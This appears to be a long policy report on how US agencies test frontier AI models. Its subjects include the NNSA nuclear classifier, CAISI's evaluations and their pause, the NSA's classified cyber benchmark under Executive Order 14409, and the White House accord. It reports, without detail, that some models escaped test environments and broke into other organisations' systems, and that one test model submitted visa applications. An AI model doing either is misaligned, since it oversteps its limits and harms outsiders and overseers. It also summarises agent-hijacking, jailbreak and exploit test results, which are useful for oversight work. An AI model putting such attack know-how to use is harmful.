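NNSA could do this because recognizing a dangerous question takes less information than answering it. Suppose a weapons designer knows that a certain measurement is critical in a bomb but hardly matters in a reactor. The designer can tell Anthropic to watch for questions about that measurement without revealing its value or what it does in the bomb. Anyone who reads the list of indicators still learns what worries the designers. NNSA presumably chose the indicators with this in mind, and Anthropic left them out of its blog post.

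Anthropic then had to check that the classifier worked, without seeing NNSA's secrets or showing NNSA its users' conversations. It used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, a figure reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

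In this preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed weapons query, these figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons queries (3.8 percent divided by 5.2 percent is about 0.73), so a set of 300 would have contained only about 80 benign prompts.

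A perfect score on 80 prompts is encouraging but does not rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of benign prompts would still have about a 9 percent chance of getting all 80 right. In real use, benign conversations far outnumber dangerous ones. If 10,000 people asked harmless nuclear questions and ten asked dangerous ones, this classifier would raise about 300 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases.

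The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real Claude conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were deliberately sending dangerous prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic said the classifier was performing well but gave no detection rate for real conversations, which would be hard to calculate because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it missed.

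Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Her objection is strongest if a bomb-maker mainly lacks secret facts, and weaker if a model could also help by explaining public physics clearly or combining scattered public information. NNSA's tests should have produced evidence on whether a model can help in these ways, but the results are secret. The classifier's existence doesn't settle the question either, because NNSA might have helped build it as a precaution even if Claude was of little use to a bomb-maker.

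It is uncertain whether NNSA still tests Claude. In early 2026, during the dispute in which the Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

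Anthropic's September 2026 system card has sections on chemical and biological evaluations but none on nuclear ones, whereas the Claude Opus 4 card had a short section on the NNSA partnership. This is only weak evidence that the tests have ended, since Anthropic never published their results. The company can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it would struggle to know which new indicators to add.

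### Secret questions and scores

A test score is misleading if the model saw the questions in training. That can easily happen when the questions and answers are online, because developers take much of their training text from the web.

Developers can't collect test questions from the web if the questions are kept on a classified network. The model runs inside the same secure environment, so the questions should never reach the developer's ordinary records, where they could end up in the training data for a later model. The developer's engineers can't tune a model to do well on questions they have never seen, even by accident. Testers can therefore ask successive models the same questions and compare the scores fairly.

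Keeping the questions secret does not help if the answers are already published. Anthropic found this problem in some tests of Claude Opus 4's ability to analyze and engineer pathogens. The tests were supposed to measure reasoning and the use of software tools, but models could get very high scores by searching the scientific literature or recalling what they had read. This matters a great deal if testers want to know whether a model could help design a new weapon, but less for a known weapon, because a correct recipe is just as dangerous if the model memorized it.

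Test questions can also stay private without being classified. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, described a NIST program, the AI Technology Evaluation, that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data. Keeping questions private is enough to keep them out of training sets. Classification also protects questions or answers that would help someone build a weapon or carry out an attack.

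But outsiders can't check a score without the questions, the marking rules and the version of the model tested. With public information, they can at least notice when a test has stopped being useful. Anthropic reported that human experts averaged 22.1 percent on a difficult virology test by the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and that even an older Claude model had beaten them. The test is therefore now too easy to show whether a new model is more dangerous than the older one.

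People without access can't make the same judgment about NNSA's tests. A low score might mean that the model knows little about nuclear weapons, but it might also mean that the questions were unclear, that the model still refused to answer some of them, or that the testers lacked the skill to get its best answers. A high score might come from questions whose answers are officially secret but have been on the internet for years. At least for Claude Opus 4, the government's results also can't be compared with the company's, because Anthropic ran no nuclear evaluations of its own.

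Agencies with the right clearances could check one another's work, and TRAINS would be an obvious place to arrange this. For example, one laboratory might write the questions and another might mark the answers without knowing which model produced them. It is unknown whether members do anything like this. The White House has not made its August 2026 framework for testing frontier models public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't see whether it requires such checks.

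The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Outsiders who rely on classified scores must place a good deal of trust in the agencies that produce them. An agency could reduce the need for trust by publishing how many questions it asked, how well human experts did on them and how much the model's score varied between attempts. It could usually do this without revealing any of the questions. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was sensitive enough to detect a dangerous model, though they would still have to trust that the agency had marked the answers correctly.

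## What did CAISI publish about its tests, and why was it told to stop?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of CAISI updates contains only a handful of reports on particular models. Most of these concern Chinese models, which CAISI tested after their release. The only reports devoted to American models date from 2024.

CAISI evaluated frontier models before release and shared information about models' capabilities with the public, but since 2024 it has rarely done both for the same model. News stories can blur this difference. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, for example, described CAISI as doing both.

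The figure of 40 is also hard to interpret because NIST did not explain what it counts as one evaluation. One chart CAISI published in May 2026 used results for 35 models. If NIST counted test runs like those, much of the total could be routine testing of publicly available models, although some of the 40 involved unreleased models.

### Joint tests with Britain

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, published its first results together with its British counterpart in late 2024. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release. They looked at what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

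CAISI may have stopped publishing such reports because it can test unreleased models only if developers choose to lend them. Developers have commercial reasons to control what people read about their models, and they can decline to lend the next one. Since 2024, the public has learned about CAISI's tests of American models mostly from the developers. For example, Anthropic reported CAISI's favorable opinion of its safeguards.

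### The DeepSeek reports

CAISI could test many of the best Chinese models without their developers' cooperation because the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their weights. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to publish evaluations of China's frontier models, and CAISI released the first on September 30. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results.

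CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and federal agencies. The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost all the benchmarks, and it solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks.

The differences in security were larger. CAISI tested whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email, would abandon a user's task to follow an attacker's instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to do so than those based on the American frontier models. In simulations, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model responded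 to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These results could help businesses choose a model if they can't run such tests themselves. They were also politically convenient. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates", and CAISI counted how often each model repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. But skeptical readers could download the DeepSeek models and run the public benchmarks themselves instead of relying on Lutnick's summary.

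CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI reached this estimate with nine benchmarks in five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model is treated like a student and each task like an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

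p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then put the abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

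Some of the evidence for the gap came from questions that DeepSeek could not have seen. The table compares SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark in which models fix real software bugs, with PortBench, a private one in which they rewrite a program in another language.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 1,260 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 999 |
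| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 800 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 749 |

V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public benchmark but 34 points behind on PortBench, the private one. The wider gap could mean that DeepSeek trained V4 on the public questions, or that PortBench is harder for weaker models. The second explanation is plausible because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also did worse on PortBench, by about as much as V4 did.

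CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It also reported that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on price and ability. In 2025, however, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

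### The June 2026 halt

On June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo, the Journal cited unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

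The text of the instruction does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it covered every report or only some, and whether it had an end date. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the story in the comment Gizmodo quoted. She told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross around April to help manage CAISI, which may explain why a White House official was giving orders to a Commerce Department office.

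The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This would be a good reason to withhold some reports, such as a detailed account of a successful attack, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the kind of report CAISI had been publishing, which consisted mostly of scores for publicly available models.

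Officials may also have wanted to avoid a conflict between agencies. The executive order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and reported that some officials thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. If CAISI had kept publishing cyber scores, it might have contradicted the new group's findings or revealed something the group meant to classify. A short pause would have given the agencies time to resolve this. That reason became weaker after August, when officials finalized the framework for testing under the order.

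Telling CAISI not to publish a report does not make the report classified. The reported instruction applied to a type of publication, regardless of what any particular report contained, and the officials who imposed it could lift it at any time.

A pause on publication is therefore easier to reverse than classification, but also easier to impose. To classify a report, an official must be able to identify the damage that disclosure would cause. Delaying publication has no comparable requirement, and the delay can last indefinitely without anyone deciding that the contents are dangerous.

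### Senator Budd's letter

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on June 26. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's role in testing and acknowledged the risk that adversaries would steal American technology. He asked the two officials to let CAISI continue its work alongside other agencies and "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published".

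Budd argued mainly that publishing test results helps America compete. He said published findings are useful to outside researchers and to companies that build models and benchmarks, and that CAISI's DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not argue that the public needs test results to hold AI companies or the government to account.

The June 30 press release *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) put the request more strongly than the letter, which left officials free to decide how much publication was possible. Budd cited the Wall Street Journal story as his source, so his request is not independent evidence that the halt took place.

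### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI resumed publishing evaluations less than six weeks after the Journal's story. On July 17, CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

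Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar result in its own tests, which found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber abilities. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A bank could use these figures to estimate how long it has to fix its systems before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best American models.

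The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also contained hacking scores for American models. CAISI used ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model must develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model earns credit for each stage it completes, up to taking control of the target. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 40.7 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1 percent and GLM-5.2 21.4 percent.

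CAISI tested versions of the American models that the public can't use, with some of their safeguards switched off. Concern about Mythos had reportedly contributed to the halt, but CAISI published Mythos's score about five weeks later. So by mid-July, the pause did not cover every result about an American model.

CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. Publishing this could encourage attackers to use the model. CAISI may have reasoned that attackers could easily find this out by downloading the model, while many defenders would not have time to test it.

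CAISI's comparison of safeguards is less reliable than its comparison of abilities. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers. It warned that the results might have been different if it had used Z.ai's service.

On July 23, CAISI (2026) and the British institute published preliminary results for Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, so defenders had a few days' warning. In one test, models tried to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

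Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. They noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the test easier than a real attack.

This time, the institutes did not name the leading American models. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that they averaged 76.2 percent, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3. The average is much higher than the score CAISI had published for Mythos Preview six days earlier. The institutes may have included newer models or run the benchmark differently. GLM-5.2's score on the same benchmark also rose between the two reports, from 21.4 to 24 percent, so a different method may explain a little of the increase.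 Without the models' names, readers can't tell whether American models had suddenly become much better at hacking.

As of December 6, 2026, the latest entry about a particular model on NIST's list was for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. Since June, CAISI has published on three Chinese models but has not published a separate report on an American one. The Associated Press's November account that CAISI had stopped publishing its research was too broad.

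The Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models probably explains this pattern, since officials could follow it while still withholding reports on American models. The halt may have changed less than the news coverage suggested, because CAISI had not published a separate report on an American model since 2024. But the public may have lost any reports CAISI would have written about the models it began testing under its May 2026 agreements.

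CAISI's most recent publications give advice on testing rather than report results. One covers how developers should prepare for incidents during training and evaluation. Another is the draft guide to measuring uplift (how much a model adds to what a person could do without it), on which NIST is accepting comments until February 22, 2027. According to Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, these documents use "super intelligence" or "SI" because Trump ordered agencies in September to stop using "AI". Anyone looking for CAISI's work now has to search for both terms.

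### Changes of director

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned the same summer, about three months after taking over in April 2026. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on July 20. He had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, wrote that he was leaving at a delicate moment for federal technology policy.

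Fall resigned six weeks after the reported halt, but there is little reason to think he did so in protest. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department has an interest in making the resignation sound routine, but CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment three days before the resignation was announced, which suggests that the dispute over publication was easing.

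Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November. The vacancy matters for publication because nobody outside the government can make CAISI release an unclassified report just by asking, and an acting director who also runs NIST may be less willing to argue with the White House about one.

### Other sources of test results

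NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, the separate program that grades models on exclusive data, began in July 2026, as Kelley reported. Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The program may show which models are useful for scientific work, but its first phase does not cover cyberattacks, so it does not replace the reports that officials told CAISI to pause.

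Scale AI, a private company that builds tests for companies and governments, has come closer to filling the gap. On October 28, it published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the benchmark contains 600 questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. The government chose chemistry as the subject.

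Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered a question even when they identified a possible dangerous use for it. Scale's researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

Scale hopes to build similar tests for the government in other subjects, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the tests are needed. It also keeps the questions private, so outsiders have to trust its judgment about which are dangerous.

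## What did the June 2026 executive order hand to the NSA?

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 gave the director of the NSA the power to decide how good at hacking an AI model must be before the government treats it as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can then choose to give the government early access. The order doesn't mention CAISI, but it also doesn't cancel the center's agreements with developers or take away its work on biological and chemical risks.

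Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Politico had published a draft on May 22 that proposed a 90-day window for government access, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The signed order cut the window to 30 days. Industry had objected to the 90-day version, and White House officials had also raised concerns about its effect on innovation, according to the accounting firm EY.

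### Who leads and who only advises

In Section 3 of the order, Trump put three officials in charge of the testing arrangements: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary acting through the director of the NSA, and the Homeland Security Secretary acting through the director of CISA. They had 60 days to develop a way to test models and to design a framework for developers who wanted to take part.

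They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who was to act through the director of NIST. They did not have to follow the advice they received.

The White House's text of the order has a second list of officials, whom the NSA director must consult on which models count as covered, including the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. The Commerce Department is not on this list. NIST therefore has a clear right to be consulted on the design of the tests, but a weaker claim on how well a model must do on them to be covered.

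The order gives the NSA the final determination, but it gives the Treasury and Homeland Security equal standing with the NSA in designing the tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray nonetheless describes the three as a consortium led by the NSA, and finds it notable that an intelligence agency makes the final determination instead of a civilian body like NIST. In practice, the NSA may still do most of the technical work, because it knows far more about hacking than the Treasury does.

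CAISI can take part indirectly because it belongs to NIST, whose director the three departments must consult. The director, Arvind Raman, is also acting head of CAISI while that post is vacant. Once CAISI has a permanent director, the departments will still have to consult Raman but not the new director.

### The secret threshold

Clause (a) of section 3 directs the three departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber abilities. They might, for example, write a set of hacking tasks, run several models on them and choose a score above which a model is covered.

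The order is slightly ambiguous about the NSA director's role. Its wording most naturally means that the director sets the threshold. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, interprets it as also giving the director the decision on each model. The difference is small if the threshold is a single score, because anyone who knows the score can apply it. It could matter a lot if applying the threshold requires judgment, such as deciding whether a model could "seriously" help an experienced attacker.

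There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. The tasks might reveal which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, or which flaws it knows about in widely used software. A published threshold would also let a developer adjust a model until it scored just below it.

But secrecy makes the rule hard to follow. Ropes & Gray points out that the public won't get to comment on the criteria, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards, and that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold. To find out, they have to ask the government. Foreign developers may be reluctant to ask, because they would be giving a model to an American intelligence agency for secret tests.

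The threshold also has to change as models improve. A threshold that only the best models reached in 2026 might soon cover nearly every new frontier model, and the government could struggle to test them all. But if the NSA kept raising it, models with abilities that alarmed officials in 2026 would no longer be covered. The order does not specify how often the NSA should revise the threshold or whether it must tell developers when it does.

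The definition is based only on cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall outside it even if it could help design a dangerous biological virus or greatly speed up AI research. The order allows the officials in charge to share their assessments outside government with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate".

### Thirty days before what?

Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

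Many accounts misstate the second step. An article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), described a review window of up to 30 days before a model's public release. It attributes a similar description to a White House fact sheet, which may help explain how the error spread. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* correctly reports that the order asks companies to share models before they reach the public, but omits the stage between sharing and public release.

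The order does not define "trusted partners". They are supposed to promote "secure innovation" and help protect critical infrastructure, so they might include banks, electricity companies and firms that repair software. The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner too. As Levi and colleagues correctly state, the government gets access first, then the partners, and then everyone else.

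Suppose a developer finds on January 4, 2027, that its unfinished model can break into most of the company's practice networks. The developer doesn't know the NSA's threshold, so it asks whether the model is covered. Government testers run the classified benchmark, and on January 18 the developer learns that the model exceeds the threshold. The order sets no deadline for this answer, which could take much longer.

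The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on March 3. It therefore gives the government access on February 1, 30 days earlier. During February, officials look for ways that criminals could misuse the model, and they and the developer agree on a list of partners.

On March 3, a few banks and electricity companies start using the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The developer releases it to the public on April 14. The developer chose the six-week gap itself, because the order doesn't set a length for the partners' stage.

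In this example, the government gets access 72 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, the government would get the model on March 15, 12 days after the partners did. Officials then could not warn the developer about a serious problem before the model left the company, or test the model before helping to decide who should receive it.

The order does not cover a developer that releases a model to the public without first giving the partners access. It also does not make clear whether the government loses access once the partners have it.

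### Protecting the model from the government's own staff

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not explain any of them. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms carefully, since the details were still open to negotiation.

Insider risk is the danger that someone with permission to use a system will steal from it or damage it. An agency could reduce this risk by recording every request that testers send to the model, or by requiring two people to approve any copying of its weights. These measures would matter less if the weights never left the company, but the order does not specify whether "access" means holding the weights or only sending questions to the model.

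Limits on use may be especially important with the NSA, which spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. A model that is good at finding unknown flaws would help with both. A developer could ask for terms that permit testing but not spying. The order allows such terms but does not require them, and it is unknown whether any developer has obtained them.

The order's final section says that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If an official leaked details of a model, the developer would have to sue under another law or under its own agreement with the government. The wording of that agreement therefore matters more to the developer than the list in the order.

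### How voluntary is it?

Trump barred officials from reading section 3 as permission to create a mandatory license for new models. Levi and colleagues found no penalties for companies that stay out, but warned that these companies might find it harder to win government contracts, get federal help with cybersecurity or become trusted partners themselves. They also advised developers to consider which staff would need security clearances.

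The bar on licensing limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

In a second reported case, from late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve access customer by customer. This went further than the order, under which the developer and the government would choose partners together, and it happened before the framework existed.

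Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was in effect running a "soft compliance" system. In her view, a company can't realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. The two June cases support her view, but both concerned limits on who could use a model, so they don't show that the government would punish a company merely for declining a test.

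### The August framework

The three departments had until August 1 to finish the framework. On August 3, a White House official said they had met the deadline and that talks about next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

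The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, discussed it with the National Cyber Director's office. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were unhappy with what they saw as an inconsistent approach to safety reviews.

Two people familiar with the meeting said that the administration would not, for now, ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models. This is a large exception because testing before release would be more useful for open-weight models, which can't be withdrawn once people have downloaded them, than for models that stay on their developers' servers. Officials may have reasoned that the best American models are not open-weight, or wanted to avoid a dispute with Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have campaigned together against early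 restrictions on open models.

After the meeting, it was unclear whether the framework was final, and the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The White House had not put any one official in charge. 高 names Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as joint leaders of the work, which would give Lutnick a larger role than the order does.

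Tucker (2026) wrote on August 7 in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while many of its details remained confidential. CBS News found in September that the White House had still not released the framework. Senators and others have since criticized or challenged the secrecy. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the framework protects developers' data as the order requires.

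### The June memorandum to security agencies

NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's memorandum three days after Trump signed the order, also gave the NSA testing work. It calls for standard methods for testing AI that the military and intelligence agencies use themselves.

The same model could go through both kinds of test. The NSA might first use the classified benchmark to find out whether an unreleased model could help criminals attack a bank. If an intelligence agency later wanted to use the model to summarize intercepted messages, it would need to know how often the summaries were wrong. The model could easily be found dangerous in the first test and reliable in the second, because being able to help criminals doesn't make its summaries less accurate.

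### The White House accord

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. The classified benchmark could measure whether a model was able to do this, but section 3 does not cover how companies supervise their models during training and testing.

On September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does cover this. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among them. Meta and Nvidia signed but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May.

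The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains that each company should set up four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. They look for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and try to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
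3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

All the reports in this system go to the board. Mascellino mentions no duty to report to the government and no role for CAISI. A company could presumably ask CAISI to be its outside evaluator, but CAISI's tests mostly measure what a model can do, and an auditor under the accord would have to examine how a company works. That would take more staff and much more access to internal records.

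The accord created no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

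The advantage of self-policing is that a company's staff can watch a model every day during training, whereas the government might see it for a month at the end. The weakness is that the same company employs the staff and presumably pays the auditor, and outsiders may never learn what either found.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a post on his social media platform on October 4, five days after the signing. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* linked the force to his meeting with the company leaders. According to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026), he said it would coordinate the government's work on AI but did not say what powers it would have.

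Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. They held their first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter, according to an announcement shared with the news site Semafor (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The full charter does not appear to be public.

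The charter gives the task force 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. If the period began on the day of the meeting, it ends on February 12, 2027. The task force began by commissioning a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research that could be used for harm, and "model control and accountability".

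The last subject is broader than anything in CAISI's 2025 mission statement, which did not mention loss of control. But the council will only write a report, and its members may not have access to unreleased models.

The task force has asked more of companies than the accord did. Stan reported that Michael is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

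It is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. The warning may therefore depend on the same informal pressure as the rest of the system. Companies might take it seriously anyway, since the Commerce Department has already used export controls against one of them.

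The reporting system also puts a Defense Department official between the companies and the rest of the government. Lutnick's 2025 statement had made CAISI the industry's main contact, and CAISI has published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Its staff would be well placed to read the reports, but it is not known whether they will receive them. Clayton and Cairncross run a separate working group on the accord.

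### Who now tests what

The table combines these arrangements with the testing that CAISI and the Energy Department were already doing.

| Subject | Who tests | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by unreleased American models | The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, under the order; CAISI, under its agreements | Which agency runs the classified tests, and whether CAISI sees the results |
| Biological and chemical weapons | CAISI, with help from other agencies' experts | How much of the testing is classified |
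| Nuclear weapons | The Energy Department | Whether it still tests Claude |
| Chinese models | CAISI | Whether the NSA tests them too |
| AI used by military and intelligence agencies | The agencies, using methods from the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence | Which methods they will publish |
| Loss of control | The companies and their auditors, under the accord | Whether any agency checks their work |
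| AI that speeds up AI research | No agency named in the order or the accord | Whether any agency tests for it anyway |

The overlap is greatest in the first row. OpenAI, for example, could lend the same unreleased model to CAISI under its agreement and to the NSA under the framework. The two agencies might test it on different tasks and disagree about how dangerous it is. The NSA would decide whether the model was covered, but CAISI could still give OpenAI its own view and suggest fixes.

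CAISI and the NSA could avoid duplicating work by sharing tasks, which would give CAISI harder and more realistic hacking tests than it has the resources to build itself. But CAISI could not publish scores from classified tasks, or explain to engineers without clearances exactly where their model had gone wrong. It therefore has good reason to keep its own unclassified hacking tests even if the NSA's are better.

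## When may the government classify a company's AI data?

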